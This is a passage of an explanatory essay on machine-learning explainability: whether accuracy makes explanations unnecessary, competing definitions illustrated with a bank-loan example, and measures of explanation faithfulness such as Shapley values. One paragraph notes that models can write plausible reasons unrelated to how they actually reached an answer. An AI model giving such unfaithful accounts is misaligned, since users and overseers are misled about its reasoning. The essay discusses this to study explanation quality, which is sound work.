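# Does explainability matter mainly when a deep learning model is not accurate enough, and what does explainability mean?

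## What is being claimed when someone says accuracy makes explanations unnecessary?

In machine learning, explainability is the degree to which people can understand why a model behaves as it does. Some researchers think people want explanations mainly because models still make too many mistakes, and that a model accurate enough for its job could be used without them. Others think explanations help people find out whether a model is good enough. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) divides the philosophers who have written on this question into those who think explanations are unnecessary if a system is accurate enough and those who ask for them even then.

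### Deep learning, black boxes and test scores

Here, a model is a program that turns an input (a photograph, a medical record, a sentence) into an output (a label, a risk score, another sentence). In deep learning, the program is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. A training procedure sets the weights. It typically starts with random ones, then repeatedly compares the network's outputs on example cases with the right answers and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. According to Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, developers choose the design of the model and the learning environment, but typically not the specific parameter values or how the model reaches an answer.

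People call such a network a black box, even though an engineer with access to it can print out every weight and trace every multiplication. Buijsman gives two reasons why this access doesn't help much. There are too many operations for anyone to survey, and the operations are "sub-symbolic", meaning that a single multiplication doesn't stand for anything a person would recognise, like "has fur" or "is over 65". So an engineer can know in general terms what the network is doing without knowing why it produced this output rather than another. This makes mistakes hard to predict. Buijsman's example is Tesla's driving software, which classified a full moon as an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway.

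One way to regain some understanding is to build an interpretable model, whose decision rule people can read directly, instead of a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for doing this wherever the stakes are high. Interpretable models include short decision trees and models that add up a handful of terms, c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a feature people understand and each c is a fixed weight, so anyone can see how much each feature added to the result. Another way is to keep the black box and apply a separate method after training to explain it, which is called post-hoc explanation. Feature attribution, for example, scores each input, such as a pixel or a word, by its influence on the output. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the network's internal parts to find the algorithm they carry out.

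Accuracy is much simpler. Developers usually split their data at random, train on one portion and hold out the rest as a test set. If the model gets k of the n test cases right, its accuracy is k/n, so 940 right out of 1,000 is 94%. Because the split is random, this number estimates how often the model will be right on new cases *drawn from the same source as the old ones*.

Reliability is how dependably a system performs in actual use, where cases often differ from those it was trained and tested on. They may come from another hospital, another season, or customers who have learned to game the system. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, and a high test score can hide a serious weakness to it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that has to recognise cars when most of the photographs of cars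 also show a highway. The highway is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the data but has no proper connection to it. Nothing in ordinary training stops the network from relying on the highway alone. The held-out test photographs show the same highways, so the test score can stay high even if the network fails to recognise a car in a field.

Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose two screening models are each correct for 98 of 100 patients, but one sends two healthy people for an unnecessary scan and the other misses two tumours. Their accuracy is identical, but a hospital would care which one it used.

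### Lipton's remark and the debate of 2017

The usual reference for the view that accuracy could be enough is Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), although Lipton does not hold that view. The paper discusses researchers' reasons for wanting interpretable models, including trust. If trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, Lipton wrote, then a sufficiently accurate model should be demonstrably trustworthy, and interpretability "would serve no purpose". That conclusion depends on the definition of trust, and Lipton went on to consider others. A person might feel more at ease with a model they understand. Or they might want confidence that the model will do well by the real objective, where this differs from the one it was trained on. For example, a police force might trust a crime forecast to be accurate but not trust it to account for racial bias in the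 arrest data, or for its own effect in sending more officers to neighbourhoods that are already over-policed.

His last sense of trust is about handing over control, which depends on which cases the model gets right as well as how many. If the model errs only where people err too, we can expect to lose nothing by letting it decide. If it errs on cases that people find easy, there may always be a reason to keep a person watching. This comparison requires only the model's answers, some human answers and the correct answers, not an explanation. So someone can deny that trust is the same as accuracy without showing that anyone needs to look inside the model.

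A year later, on 7 December 2017, a symposium on interpretable machine learning took up the disagreement at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), one of the field's main meetings, in Long Beach, California. NeurIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the official description, announced a moderated debate, but it also showed that the organisers leaned towards interpretability. It said that black-box models would not suffice for safe self-driving cars, because "we need methods of understanding their rare but costly mistakes". NeurIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017) lists the panel. Simard and Caruana were also among the symposium's organisers, according to the proceedings by Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues (2017), *Interpretable Machine Learning*.

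LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook, argued that interpretability is not necessary, and Caruana argued that it is. This summary relies on second-hand accounts, so the exact wording may be unreliable. LeCun made a comparison with medicine, where drugs go through trials in stages, beginning with animals, and where people took aspirin for a long time before anyone knew how it worked. He argued that testing is what counts in the end. Caruana answered that people may find faults in the testing only if they can interpret the results, and he cited a pneumonia model that had rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. LeCun apparently conceded only that testing requires care.

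The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Both men wanted systems that work, but they differed on whether a careful tester who cannot interpret the model will notice that the test is faulty.

LeCun's position also did not depend on models becoming nearly perfect. Quartz's *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions* counts him among those who say that machines will inevitably make mistakes, and who suggest studying trends in the machines' decisions and rebuilding the machines accordingly. According to Quartz, the people who demand a reason for each decision are the ones who think algorithms can be perfected. On LeCun's view, explanations may be unnecessary even while a model still makes errors, provided someone keeps count of the errors, which is not quite the same as claiming that explanations matter only while models are inaccurate.

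People outside the symposium were having the same argument. Axios' *The battle behind making machines more human-like* reported that earlier in 2017 Peter Norvig, Google's head of research, said nobody should expect intelligent computers to explain themselves, since humans are not very good at giving the true reasons for their own decisions. David Ferrucci, who had led IBM's Watson project, disagreed because he wanted an explanation that he could critique.

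### Three things the claim can mean

People who say that accuracy makes explanations unnecessary can mean at least three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

The crudest version of the claim is that a high score on a held-out test set is enough. This version is weak for reasons unrelated to explanations. The score covers only cases like those in the test set, it doesn't distinguish minor mistakes from serious ones, and it can be high for a bad reason, as in the highway example. Defending the claim requires assuming that the test cases resemble the cases in use and that all errors are about equally serious. Both assumptions are roughly true for some tasks, and the claim looks fine for those.

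A more careful version of the claim relies on proven reliability in use instead of a test score, which seems closer to what LeCun meant. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar et al., 2023), a collection of opinions, Max Welling was not too worried about understanding every part of a model, as long as it can be certified for the domains where people want to use it. He noted that he flies in airplanes without knowing how their software works. But he thought systems whose reasoning people cannot follow would be unacceptable for some applications, such as decisions that affect people's lives. In the same collection, Kyunghyun Cho proposed treating deep learning systems like drugs, by testing them in trials for a carefully defined population and condition, though he also called interpretability an extremely useful extra.

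How strict this version is depends on how "reliability" is defined. The strictest definition that Buijsman discusses comes from Durán and Jongsma, whose "computational reliabilism" holds that people are justified in believing a system's results when a reliable process produces them. Their indicators of a reliable process include expert knowledge as well as test accuracy. A system that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on a technical test, but it would still not count as reliable, because experts know that facial structure doesn't reliably indicate criminality.

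That requirement helps a lot, but it has a limit. An expert can reject the face-scoring system from a description of its inputs and outputs alone. The car classifier would pass the same inspection, since a photograph is a suitable input for recognising a car. The problem is which part of the photograph the network relies on, and a description of inputs and outputs doesn't include that. A tester might still catch the problem by trying cars on plain backgrounds, if they think to vary the background.

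In the remaining version of the claim, accuracy doesn't determine whether a system needs explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, agree that many systems need no explanation, and they give two conditions, either of which is enough. The first is that unacceptable results have no significant consequences. The second is that people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real applications, that they trust its decisions even though it isn't perfect. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

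Everywhere else, they argue, people need explanations because the problem has been formalised incompletely. They distinguish this *incompleteness* from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and reason with it. Incompleteness means that something people care about was left out of the formal problem, so there is no number to compute for it.

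Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations of this kind. A scientist wants knowledge, which nobody can completely define. Engineers want a complex system to be safe but cannot list every scenario in which it might fail. A lender wants fair loan decisions, but fairness may be too abstract to encode, or the data may contain a bias that nobody anticipated. A clinical system may optimise cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. Finally, two well-defined goals, such as privacy and prediction quality, may conflict in ways nobody fully knows, so someone has to decide case by case.

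If this is right, more accuracy helps in only some of these situations. The cholesterol system could predict cholesterol perfectly and still recommend treatments that patients abandon. A scientist with a perfect predictor might know no more about the mechanism than before. More accuracy partly helps with safety, because a more accurate system probably fails in fewer untested scenarios, but the people running it still don't know which ones.

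The argument does not establish that explanations are the only remedy. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves call them one of the ways to make the effects of such gaps visible. Buijsman cites Krishnan, who responds to the worry about discrimination by arguing that access to the distribution of a system's outcomes is enough to identify biases, without examining how the system works inside. That seems correct for groups someone has thought to compare, but it helps less with biases nobody had in mind, which are the ones Doshi-Velez and Kim were worried about.

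Their second condition is also consistent with the "proven reliability" version of the claim, because it means a system with a long enough record in real applications needs no explanation. The two positions differ on whether explanations are needed by default and on how often such a record exists for a complex task.

Mucsányi and colleagues accept the two conditions as generally sound but object to all three examples. Society does ask for some insight into how ad servers profile people. Postal sorting systems need debugging, and explanations may reveal security risks in them. An aviation company has to stay in control of whatever situation its collision avoidance system meets, even if passengers never ask for an explanation. Their objection is that the need for an explanation depends on who would receive it, which the examples leave out, and that almost any system has someone who needs one.

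The objection works better against the examples than against the conditions, because saying that an explanation is useful to the people who maintain a system is much weaker than saying that it is necessary before anyone may use the system. But the objection does apply to Welling's airplane. The passenger doesn't know how the software works, but it doesn't follow that the engineers could have certified it without knowing.

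### The reply that reliability and explainability are coupled

Every version of the claim that good performance is enough assumes that people can establish a system's reliability without explanations. The main reply is that the two can't be separated so easily. David Gunning, who managed a large research programme on explainable AI for DARPA, the US military's research agency, told Communications of the ACM that people need a more fine-tuned model of what a system is doing so that they know when they can trust it and when they shouldn't. An overall accuracy of 94% doesn't show which cases the system gets wrong. Melanie Mitchell, in the collection by Goldblum and colleagues, went further and said that understanding the mechanisms inside AI systems would give insight into their capabilities and limitations "that we can't discover from behavioral observations alone". Scorzato's *Reliability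 and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, a paper in the philosophy of science, argues that deep networks differ so much from ordinary scientific models that standard error analysis is not enough to judge their reliability.

A second part of the reply is that explanations can help developers fix a model. Mucsányi and colleagues contrast two ways of making a model work in new environments. Developers can keep finding new tests and training the model on whatever it fails, with no obvious end. Or they can find out which cues the model uses, and then train it to rely on ones that will carry over. Mucsányi and colleagues call the second way "understand first, fix after" and think it scales better.

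Both strands are empirical claims, and either could be false. An explanation might not match what the network computes, in which case the developer fixes the wrong thing. Or it might be correct but add nothing beyond what the developer could have learned sooner from a few hundred well-chosen test cases. The coupling holds in practice only if people with explanations find or fix failures that equally careful people would not, given the same time but only the model's inputs and outputs.

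## What does "explainable" mean, and why is there no agreed definition?

Researchers don't agree on what counts as an explanation, and they can't test whether explanations help people find faults until they define the term. Some call a model explainable if it is simple enough to follow. Others use the word for a complicated model that comes with a separate account of its outputs. "Interpretable" is sometimes used as a synonym for "explainable" and sometimes to mean nearly the opposite.

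The definitions are easier to compare on a concrete case. Suppose a bank wants to predict who will repay a loan, and it has three equally accurate models to choose from:

- A linear model with five plain inputs: income, existing debt, years in the current job, recent missed payments and the age of the oldest account. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
- A linear model with 2,000 inputs that engineers derived from the bank's records, such as the logarithm of the ratio between two months' card spending.
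- A neural network that takes sixty ordinary entries from the application form and credit file. It comes with a feature attribution, which might give missed payments a score of −0.31 and income +0.12.

### Explainability as a property of the model

Lipton uses "transparency" for an understanding of how a model works, and divides it into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

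A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. At ten seconds per multiplication, the five-input linear model takes under a minute and the 2,000-input one takes about five and a half hours. A neural network with 16,100 weights, including two hidden layers of 100 units each, takes about 45 hours. But a tiny network with four inputs and two hidden layers of 16 units needs only 336 multiplications, which take less than an hour. A small neural network can therefore be easier to simulate than a large linear model. Lipton made the same point, writing that very large linear models, rule lists and decision trees could be less transparent than a compact network.

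A model is decomposable if every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The five-input model is decomposable, but the 2,000-input model is not, because nobody has an intuition about its inputs. The network isn't either, because its hidden units have no intuitive meaning, even though its inputs do. Lipton warned against relying on this property too much, because an input's weight can change depending on which other inputs are in the model. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

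Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Researchers can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks. The 2,000-input model meets this standard as well as the five-input one does, although it fails the other two standards.

Rudin defines an interpretable model more loosely, as one whose form is constrained to be useful to someone or to reflect knowledge of the field. For example, a bank might require that the predicted risk never falls when missed payments rise. For data in tables, Rudin often favours sparsity, meaning few inputs, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. She doesn't think sparsity works everywhere, and she says there can never be a single definition of interpretability. Under her definition, models can also be more or less interpretable, so a network with the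 missed-payments constraint would be slightly more interpretable than one without it.

### Explanations added afterwards

The bank's feature attribution is a post-hoc explanation. Other kinds include a written justification, a picture of what a unit in the network responds to, and a list of similar past applicants. Lipton remarks that if humans are interpretable at all, it is in this post-hoc sense, since people may reach a decision by one process and explain it by another.

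Rudin objects to calling most of these things explanations. Her example is a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, even though the original never uses race. The rule would describe a trend in the predictions but be wrong about how the original model makes them. Rudin would call it a "summary of predictions", which seems less misleading.

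Not everyone follows her, and the usual vocabulary gives an odd result for the bank's three models. If explainability means having a post-hoc explanation, only the network is explainable. The five-input model has no such explanation because nobody thought it needed one.

### Explainability as an effect on a person

Doshi-Velez and Kim call a system interpretable if its workings can be explained to a person or presented in some other form the person understands. On this view, inspecting the model isn't enough to show that it is interpretable, and it has to be tested with people. The bank could show loan officers an application and an explanation, then ask them to predict the model's output. Officers who find five weights and a sum confusing might predict it correctly from the attribution.

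Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that most researchers in the field relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. Philosophers and psychologists had long studied how people choose and judge explanations, and had found that cognitive biases and social expectations influence both. This is a good reason to test explanations on their intended users, who are rarely machine learning researchers. But it is also a problem for defining explainability by its effect on people, because an untrue explanation can satisfy people whose judgements are biased.

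The international standard for AI terminology, ISO/IEC (2022), defines an AI system as explainable if it can express the important factors behind its results "in a way that humans can understand". This definition combines a claim about the system with an effect on people. ITI (2022), a trade association of technology companies, adopted the ISO wording and adds that the explanation should show why the system made its decision, without arguing that the decision was the best one. The network with its attribution fits this definition well, provided that the factors with high scores did influence the result. The 2,000-input model could print its ten largest contributions, but an applicant would learn little from an entry such as the logarithm of a spending ratio.

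### Explainability as a relation

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and purpose. Under this definition, a model is explainable if there is a representation that is accurate to the model, uses a language the audience understands, and achieves its purpose. The same model can therefore be explainable to a statistician but not to a patient.

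Merry and colleagues also propose a test. The explainer divides the model into parts, states a hypothesis about what each part does, and gives evidence for it. The explainer then does the same for how the parts combine. In the five-input model, each part is a weight ("each missed payment lowers the score by 12 points") and the parts combine by addition. The researchers applied the test to a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke. The model has 12 predictors and 3 interaction terms, and they needed 12 hypotheses for the predictors, 4 for groups of predictors and 1 for the whole model.

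Large linear models pass half of this test. Merry and colleagues discuss a regression with 10,000 inputs, where anyone can say what each weight does. It is correct to say that the model adds up all 10,000 weighted inputs, but most audiences can't use that explanation. If the inputs fall into meaningful groups, such as demographics and lab results, the explainer can combine them group by group. If engineers generated the inputs automatically, there may be no such groups. The same applies to the bank's 2,000 inputs.

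A feature attribution can be evidence for a hypothesis about what the model does, but it is not an explanation by itself, because a list of scores is not a hypothesis.

Merry and colleagues' argument about dense neural networks, where every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, is weaker. The tiny network with 336 connections has 2³³⁶ possible subsets of connections, or about 10¹⁰¹, which is too many to search for meaningful parts. But a linear model with 2,000 inputs has 2²⁰⁰⁰ subsets of inputs, and dividing it into parts is trivial. The difficulty must come from the lack of visible boundaries between parts in a dense network, which they also point out. Whether there are boundaries that researchers can find but not see directly is an open empirical question, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to answer it. Merry and colleagues do say that their test is sufficient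 but not necessary, so a model that fails it might still be explainable.

### The same words with different meanings

So far the definitions differ in what they emphasise. Some recent papers contradict each other outright.

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) treats interpretability as a matter of structure, meaning whether people can understand or approximate the model's inner workings. Explainability is a matter of scientific content, meaning whether people can connect what they found there to existing knowledge of the field. For example, astronomers use simple curves to describe the density of dark matter around galaxies. They know how each parameter changes the curve, so the model is interpretable, but they cannot explain why the curve has that shape.

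According to Gambhir and colleagues, a model that is explainable but not interpretable generally does not exist, because people have to identify something in a model before they can relate it to anything else. Moshkovitz, Srinivas, Rudin and colleagues (2026) use the words differently in *Position*. For them, explainability methods are post-hoc, and interpretable models are designed so that people can read their logic. By these definitions, a black box with an attribution is explainable but not interpretable, and this is the most common case in the field. Gambhir and colleagues would have to say that the attribution had made the network partly interpretable.

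In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues use "interpretability" for any work that explains or analyses an AI model, which includes most of what Moshkovitz and colleagues call explainability. Definitions differ even within physics. Gambhir and colleagues say that interpretability has nothing to do with the data, whereas the review *Machine Learning for Multi-messenger Probes of New Physics and Cosmology* (2026) says that it always involves the data.

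For the bank's three models, the definitions give roughly these verdicts:

| Definition | Five plain inputs | 2,000 engineered inputs | Network with attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatable (Lipton) | Yes | No | No |
| Decomposable (Lipton) | Yes | No | No |
| Algorithmically transparent (Lipton) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interpretable by design (Rudin) | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Has a post-hoc explanation (Moshkovitz and colleagues) | No | No | Yes |
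| Understandable to a person (Doshi-Velez and Kim) | Probably | Unlikely | Depends on a test with people |
| Expresses the important factors (ISO/IEC) | Yes | Only if people understand the inputs | Yes, if the attribution is right |
| Accurate, understood and fit for a purpose (Merry and colleagues) | Yes | Probably not | Not from the attribution alone |
| Connects to knowledge of the field (Gambhir and colleagues) | Yes, if the weights make sense to lenders | Probably not | Partly, at best |

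Some of these are judgement calls. Several entries in that column would be different for a bank that already had good names and groupings for its 2,000 inputs.

### Does the word mean anything precise?

Krishnan argued in 2020 that "interpretability" and related terms have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, which makes them hard to use for solving the problems that led people to ask for interpretability. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can say whether a technical property, such as having few inputs, is the correct formal definition.

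The bank example supports part of this. We can't say whether the network is explainable until we choose one of the definitions in the table. This problem is worst for deep learning. Apart from the definition for post-hoc explanations, the definitions mostly agree about the five-input model, so "explainable" does have clear cases, but people don't argue about those.

The charge is less convincing against the individual definitions. Algorithmic transparency is precise because it depends on whether there is a proof of convergence. Simulatability is vague only about what counts as a reasonable time, and a bank could settle that by setting a limit in its policy, such as ten minutes. Lipton had already concluded more modestly in 2016 that any claim about interpretability should fix a specific definition. Using one name for several precise concepts is a nuisance, but people can fix that by naming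 them separately.

Krishnan seems right that studying the word won't show which precise concept is the correct one. But the bank may not need to know. It can ask whether simulatability helps a loan officer catch data-entry errors, which is a question about loan officers rather than definitions. Krishnan also recommends restating the discussion in terms of the ends that interpretability is supposed to serve, though she thinks many of those ends don't require it.

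### How often researchers define their goal

Moshkovitz and colleagues tried to measure how common the problem is. They collected papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three main machine learning conferences. They give the years as 2023 and 2024, although their appendix also has a column for ICLR 2025. They searched the abstracts for words like "explainable" and "interpretable", then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the 617 papers that were mainly about the subject. They also used it to answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper.

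It found that 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution and 11% contained a formal definition of their goal. About 20% emphasised theory, but the theory usually concerned something peripheral to explainability. Only 11% reported a study with human users.

To check the language model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. A 12% error rate hardly matters for a figure like 77%, but it could in principle produce a figure of 11% even if the true figure were zero. That probably didn't happen here, since the same procedure found no formal definitions among papers from CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference. Still, the 11% is a rough number. The question also covered only *mathematical* definitions, so a paper that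 carefully defined its goal in words would count as having none. Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves say that a good problem statement need not be purely mathematical.

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods. Of these, 24 had used feature attribution, and they named 16 different techniques for it. Eighteen said they had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 10 said they had picked it because it had rigorous research behind it. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Yet 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

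The survey also shows how a definition can affect a result. Nine of its 43 respondents had used only interpretable models. Because the researchers had defined explainability as post-hoc, they left these nine out of the main figures. Seven of the nine said their method had helped significantly, compared with 15 of the other 34. Nine people are far too few to show that interpretable models work better, but a definition that included them would have raised the share reporting significant help from 44% to 51%.

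Moshkovitz and colleagues attribute the lack of an agreed definition partly to the field developing methods before it set objectives. Deep learning developed in the same order, but they argue that it had accuracy to show which methods were improving, while explainability has had no comparable signal. A researcher could therefore publish a new attribution method without saying what problem it solved, and no later result would prove them wrong.

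### Two remedies from 2026

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues think a single mathematical definition is possible (*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, 2026). A symmetry is a change to one thing that leaves another the same. For example, changing the sign of z does not change |z|, an example used in a related paper, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026). Barbiero and colleagues propose four conditions based on symmetries and call a model interpretable for a given user if it meets all four.

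*Inference equivariance* means that the user can predict the model. There are two routes from an application to a prediction in the user's terms. The user can translate the application into familiar terms and predict the outcome in their head, or the model can predict it and the user can translate the result. Both routes must lead to the same answer for every possible input. Nobody can check this directly for most models. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels already has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10³⁰. (The paper says that this is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is an exaggeration, but it is certainly too many.)

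*Information invariance* makes the check more manageable by requiring a much shorter summary of the input that keeps everything relevant to the prediction. The user then only has to predict the model's output from the summary.

*Concept-closure invariance* means that the model's terms and the user's terms apply to the same things. Translating "black" as "noir" preserves the meaning because both words apply to the same objects. Similarly, if the bank's model has a variable called "stable employment", it should apply to the same applicants a loan officer would describe that way.

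*Structural invariance* means that the model's rule has a form the user can reason with. Suppose a rule approves people who have exactly one of two things. Someone who can only reason by adding up points cannot reproduce that rule, however short it is, so the model is not interpretable for them, though it may be for someone else.

The five-input model passes if the loan officer can add. The 2,000-input model probably fails because of its concepts, and the network fails because of its structure. Barbiero and colleagues explicitly exclude ordinary feature attribution because it works on the original inputs and doesn't guarantee a short summary.

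They hypothesise that the four conditions are sufficient, but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that they haven't specified how breaking a symmetry makes an explanation method fail. It also warns of a streetlight effect, in which researchers who look only for structure that people find natural may overlook other structure that affects the model's behaviour. This second objection is serious for anyone who wants to use explanations to find faults, since there is no reason to expect faults to involve familiar concepts. The framework also takes the user's ways of reasoning as given. Somebody would have to find out what loan officers can reason about, and the mathematics doesn't help with that.

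Orgad and colleagues judge interpretability research by whether its insights led someone to make a decision outside the field that they would not have made otherwise. They don't try to define what makes a model interpretable. They grade the work on how concrete the proposed action is and how well it has been validated. A claim that the work "could inform safety research" scores low on both. To score high, researchers need to carry out the action and compare the result with simpler approaches, such as rewording the model's instructions or training it further.

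By this standard, whether the bank's attribution is actionable depends on what people achieve with it. Suppose it shows the developers that the network relies heavily on postcode, they remove postcode, and the new network works better in regions where the old one did badly. Then the attribution was actionable, unless they would have found the problem just as easily by comparing error rates between regions. If nobody reads the attribution, it isn't actionable. The same applies to the five-input model, which could be perfectly readable and never change a decision.

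The two proposals can disagree about the same method. A sparse autoencoder describes a network's internal activity using a long list of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Barbiero and colleagues exclude sparse autoencoders because the rest of the computation has no definite structure that a user could reason with. Orgad and colleagues include model-editing methods that rely on sparse autoencoders among their examples of concrete, validated work, although they also report that simpler methods often steer language models better. The two titles also use "actionable" differently. Barbiero and colleagues call a definition actionable if people can test whether a model meets it and design models that do, while Orgad and colleagues call research actionable if people do something with it.

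Orgad and colleagues' criterion is the more useful one for the dispute about accuracy because it comes close to testing what explanations add. But to identify a decision that nobody would have made without the explanation, researchers have to compare against people who lacked it, which is slow and expensive. Some basic research will also look useless by this criterion for years. Orgad and colleagues accept this and don't require every paper to meet the criterion, noting David Bau's argument that nobody yet knows which techniques will turn out to matter.

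### One definition or one per purpose

A separate definition of explainability for each purpose seems to be enough, and is probably better than a single definition. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change. A counterfactual explanation, which is already well defined, gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have altered the outcome ("with £2,000 less debt, we would have approved the loan"). That would be of little use to an auditor who suspects that the model uses postcode as a proxy for ethnicity, and who needs to know how it treats thousands of applicants. A definition broad enough to cover both needs would specify very little about what an explanation should contain.

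ISO/IEC (2025), a technical specification on explainability, starts from the objectives of different stakeholders, including developers, auditors, regulators and the people subject to a decision.

Without an agreed definition, people may choose whichever one their system already meets. If a regulation requires loan models to be "explainable" without defining the term, a bank can pick the definition in the table that suits its model. Merry and colleagues similarly criticise the informal standard of knowing explainability when one sees it, which no auditor can check. The regulator or researcher therefore has to specify the audience, the purpose and the test before anyone looks at the results.

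Whether explanations matter mainly while models are inaccurate also depends on who the explanation is for and why they want it. A more accurate model doesn't obviously make an explanation less necessary for a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change. A developer looking for failures might well need explanations less as failures become rarer, unless the remaining ones are also the hardest to find by testing.

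## Can we measure whether an explanation is right?

The feature attribution for the bank's network gave missed payments a score of −0.31. A loan officer would probably believe this score, because missed payments ought to count against an applicant. But the officer would believe the same score just as readily if the network ignored missed payments and relied on postcode, because the officer can't tell the two cases apart from the score.

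Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it matches what the model actually computes. "There is a highway in the picture" may be a faithful explanation of why a network detected a car, even though it sounds like a bad reason. An explanation that is plausible but not faithful is more dangerous. Some models write out reasons for their answers, and Camburu (2020) warned in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* that a correct argument can reassure users even if it had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Camburu looked for cases where such a model contradicts itself, such as writing both that there is a dog in an image and that there isn't. A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but the fault could be in the explanation or in the model's decision process.

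Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, argue that developers should check an explanation's faithfulness first, because an unfaithful explanation may lead users to trust a bad system or reject a good one. They also admit that faithfulness is hard to define and evaluate. Many practitioners in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey did not know how to check an explanation at all. We can't simply compare an explanation with the true one, because we need these methods only when we don't know the true one. Even a tiny model may also have more than one true explanation.

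### What "the influence of an input" means

Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the applicant has a job (x₁ = 1) and no recent missed payments (x₂ = 1). The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ AND x₂, which outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. If an applicant meets both conditions and gets the loan, how much did the job contribute to the approval?

To answer, we need a baseline that represents absent inputs, and here we can use (0, 0). One method removes a single input from the full set. Removing the job lowers the output by f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1, and removing the clean payment record also lowers it by 1, so both inputs score 1. Another method adds a single input to the baseline. Adding the job changes the output by f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) = 0, and adding only the clean record also changes it by 0, so both inputs score 0.

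The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages over every order in which the inputs could arrive. With n inputs in a set N, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset S of N that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. For two inputs there are only two such sets, the empty set and the other input, and each has weight ½. The job adds 0 if it arrives first and 1 if it arrives second, so its score is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. The clean record also gets ½.

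It helps to do the same for a more generous bank that approves anyone with a job OR a clean record:

| Method | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one input | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Add one input to the baseline | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. Removal measures whether the input was necessary, and addition measures whether it was enough by itself. The Shapley value divides the total change in output between the inputs, but it can't distinguish a bank that requires both conditions from one that accepts either. "The influence of x₁" has no definite meaning until we specify which of these we are measuring. Camburu similarly concluded that a prediction often has more than one correct explanation in terms of its inputs, and that two popular families of methods target different ones without their designers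 mentioning it.

Shapley values also depend on the baseline. If we start the AND model from (0, 1), a person with no job and a clean record, the values become 1 and 0. For an image, the baseline might be a black picture. SHAP, a popular method that uses Shapley values, typically takes its baseline from the training data.

### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attributions at work. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists mostly cared whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs, rather than whether the scores were equal.

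The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. *Feature agreement*, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, while *rank agreement* counts only the shared features that are in the same position in both. They compared six explanation methods on four datasets, which covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the 11 highest-scoring words. For a network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs had negative rank correlations on some cases, meaning the two methods tended to order the features in opposite ways.

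Agreement on the defendant data looked somewhat better when the order of the features didn't count, but the comparison covered the top five of only seven features. Two random lists of five would share about 3.6 features on average, so chance alone would give an agreement of about 0.71.

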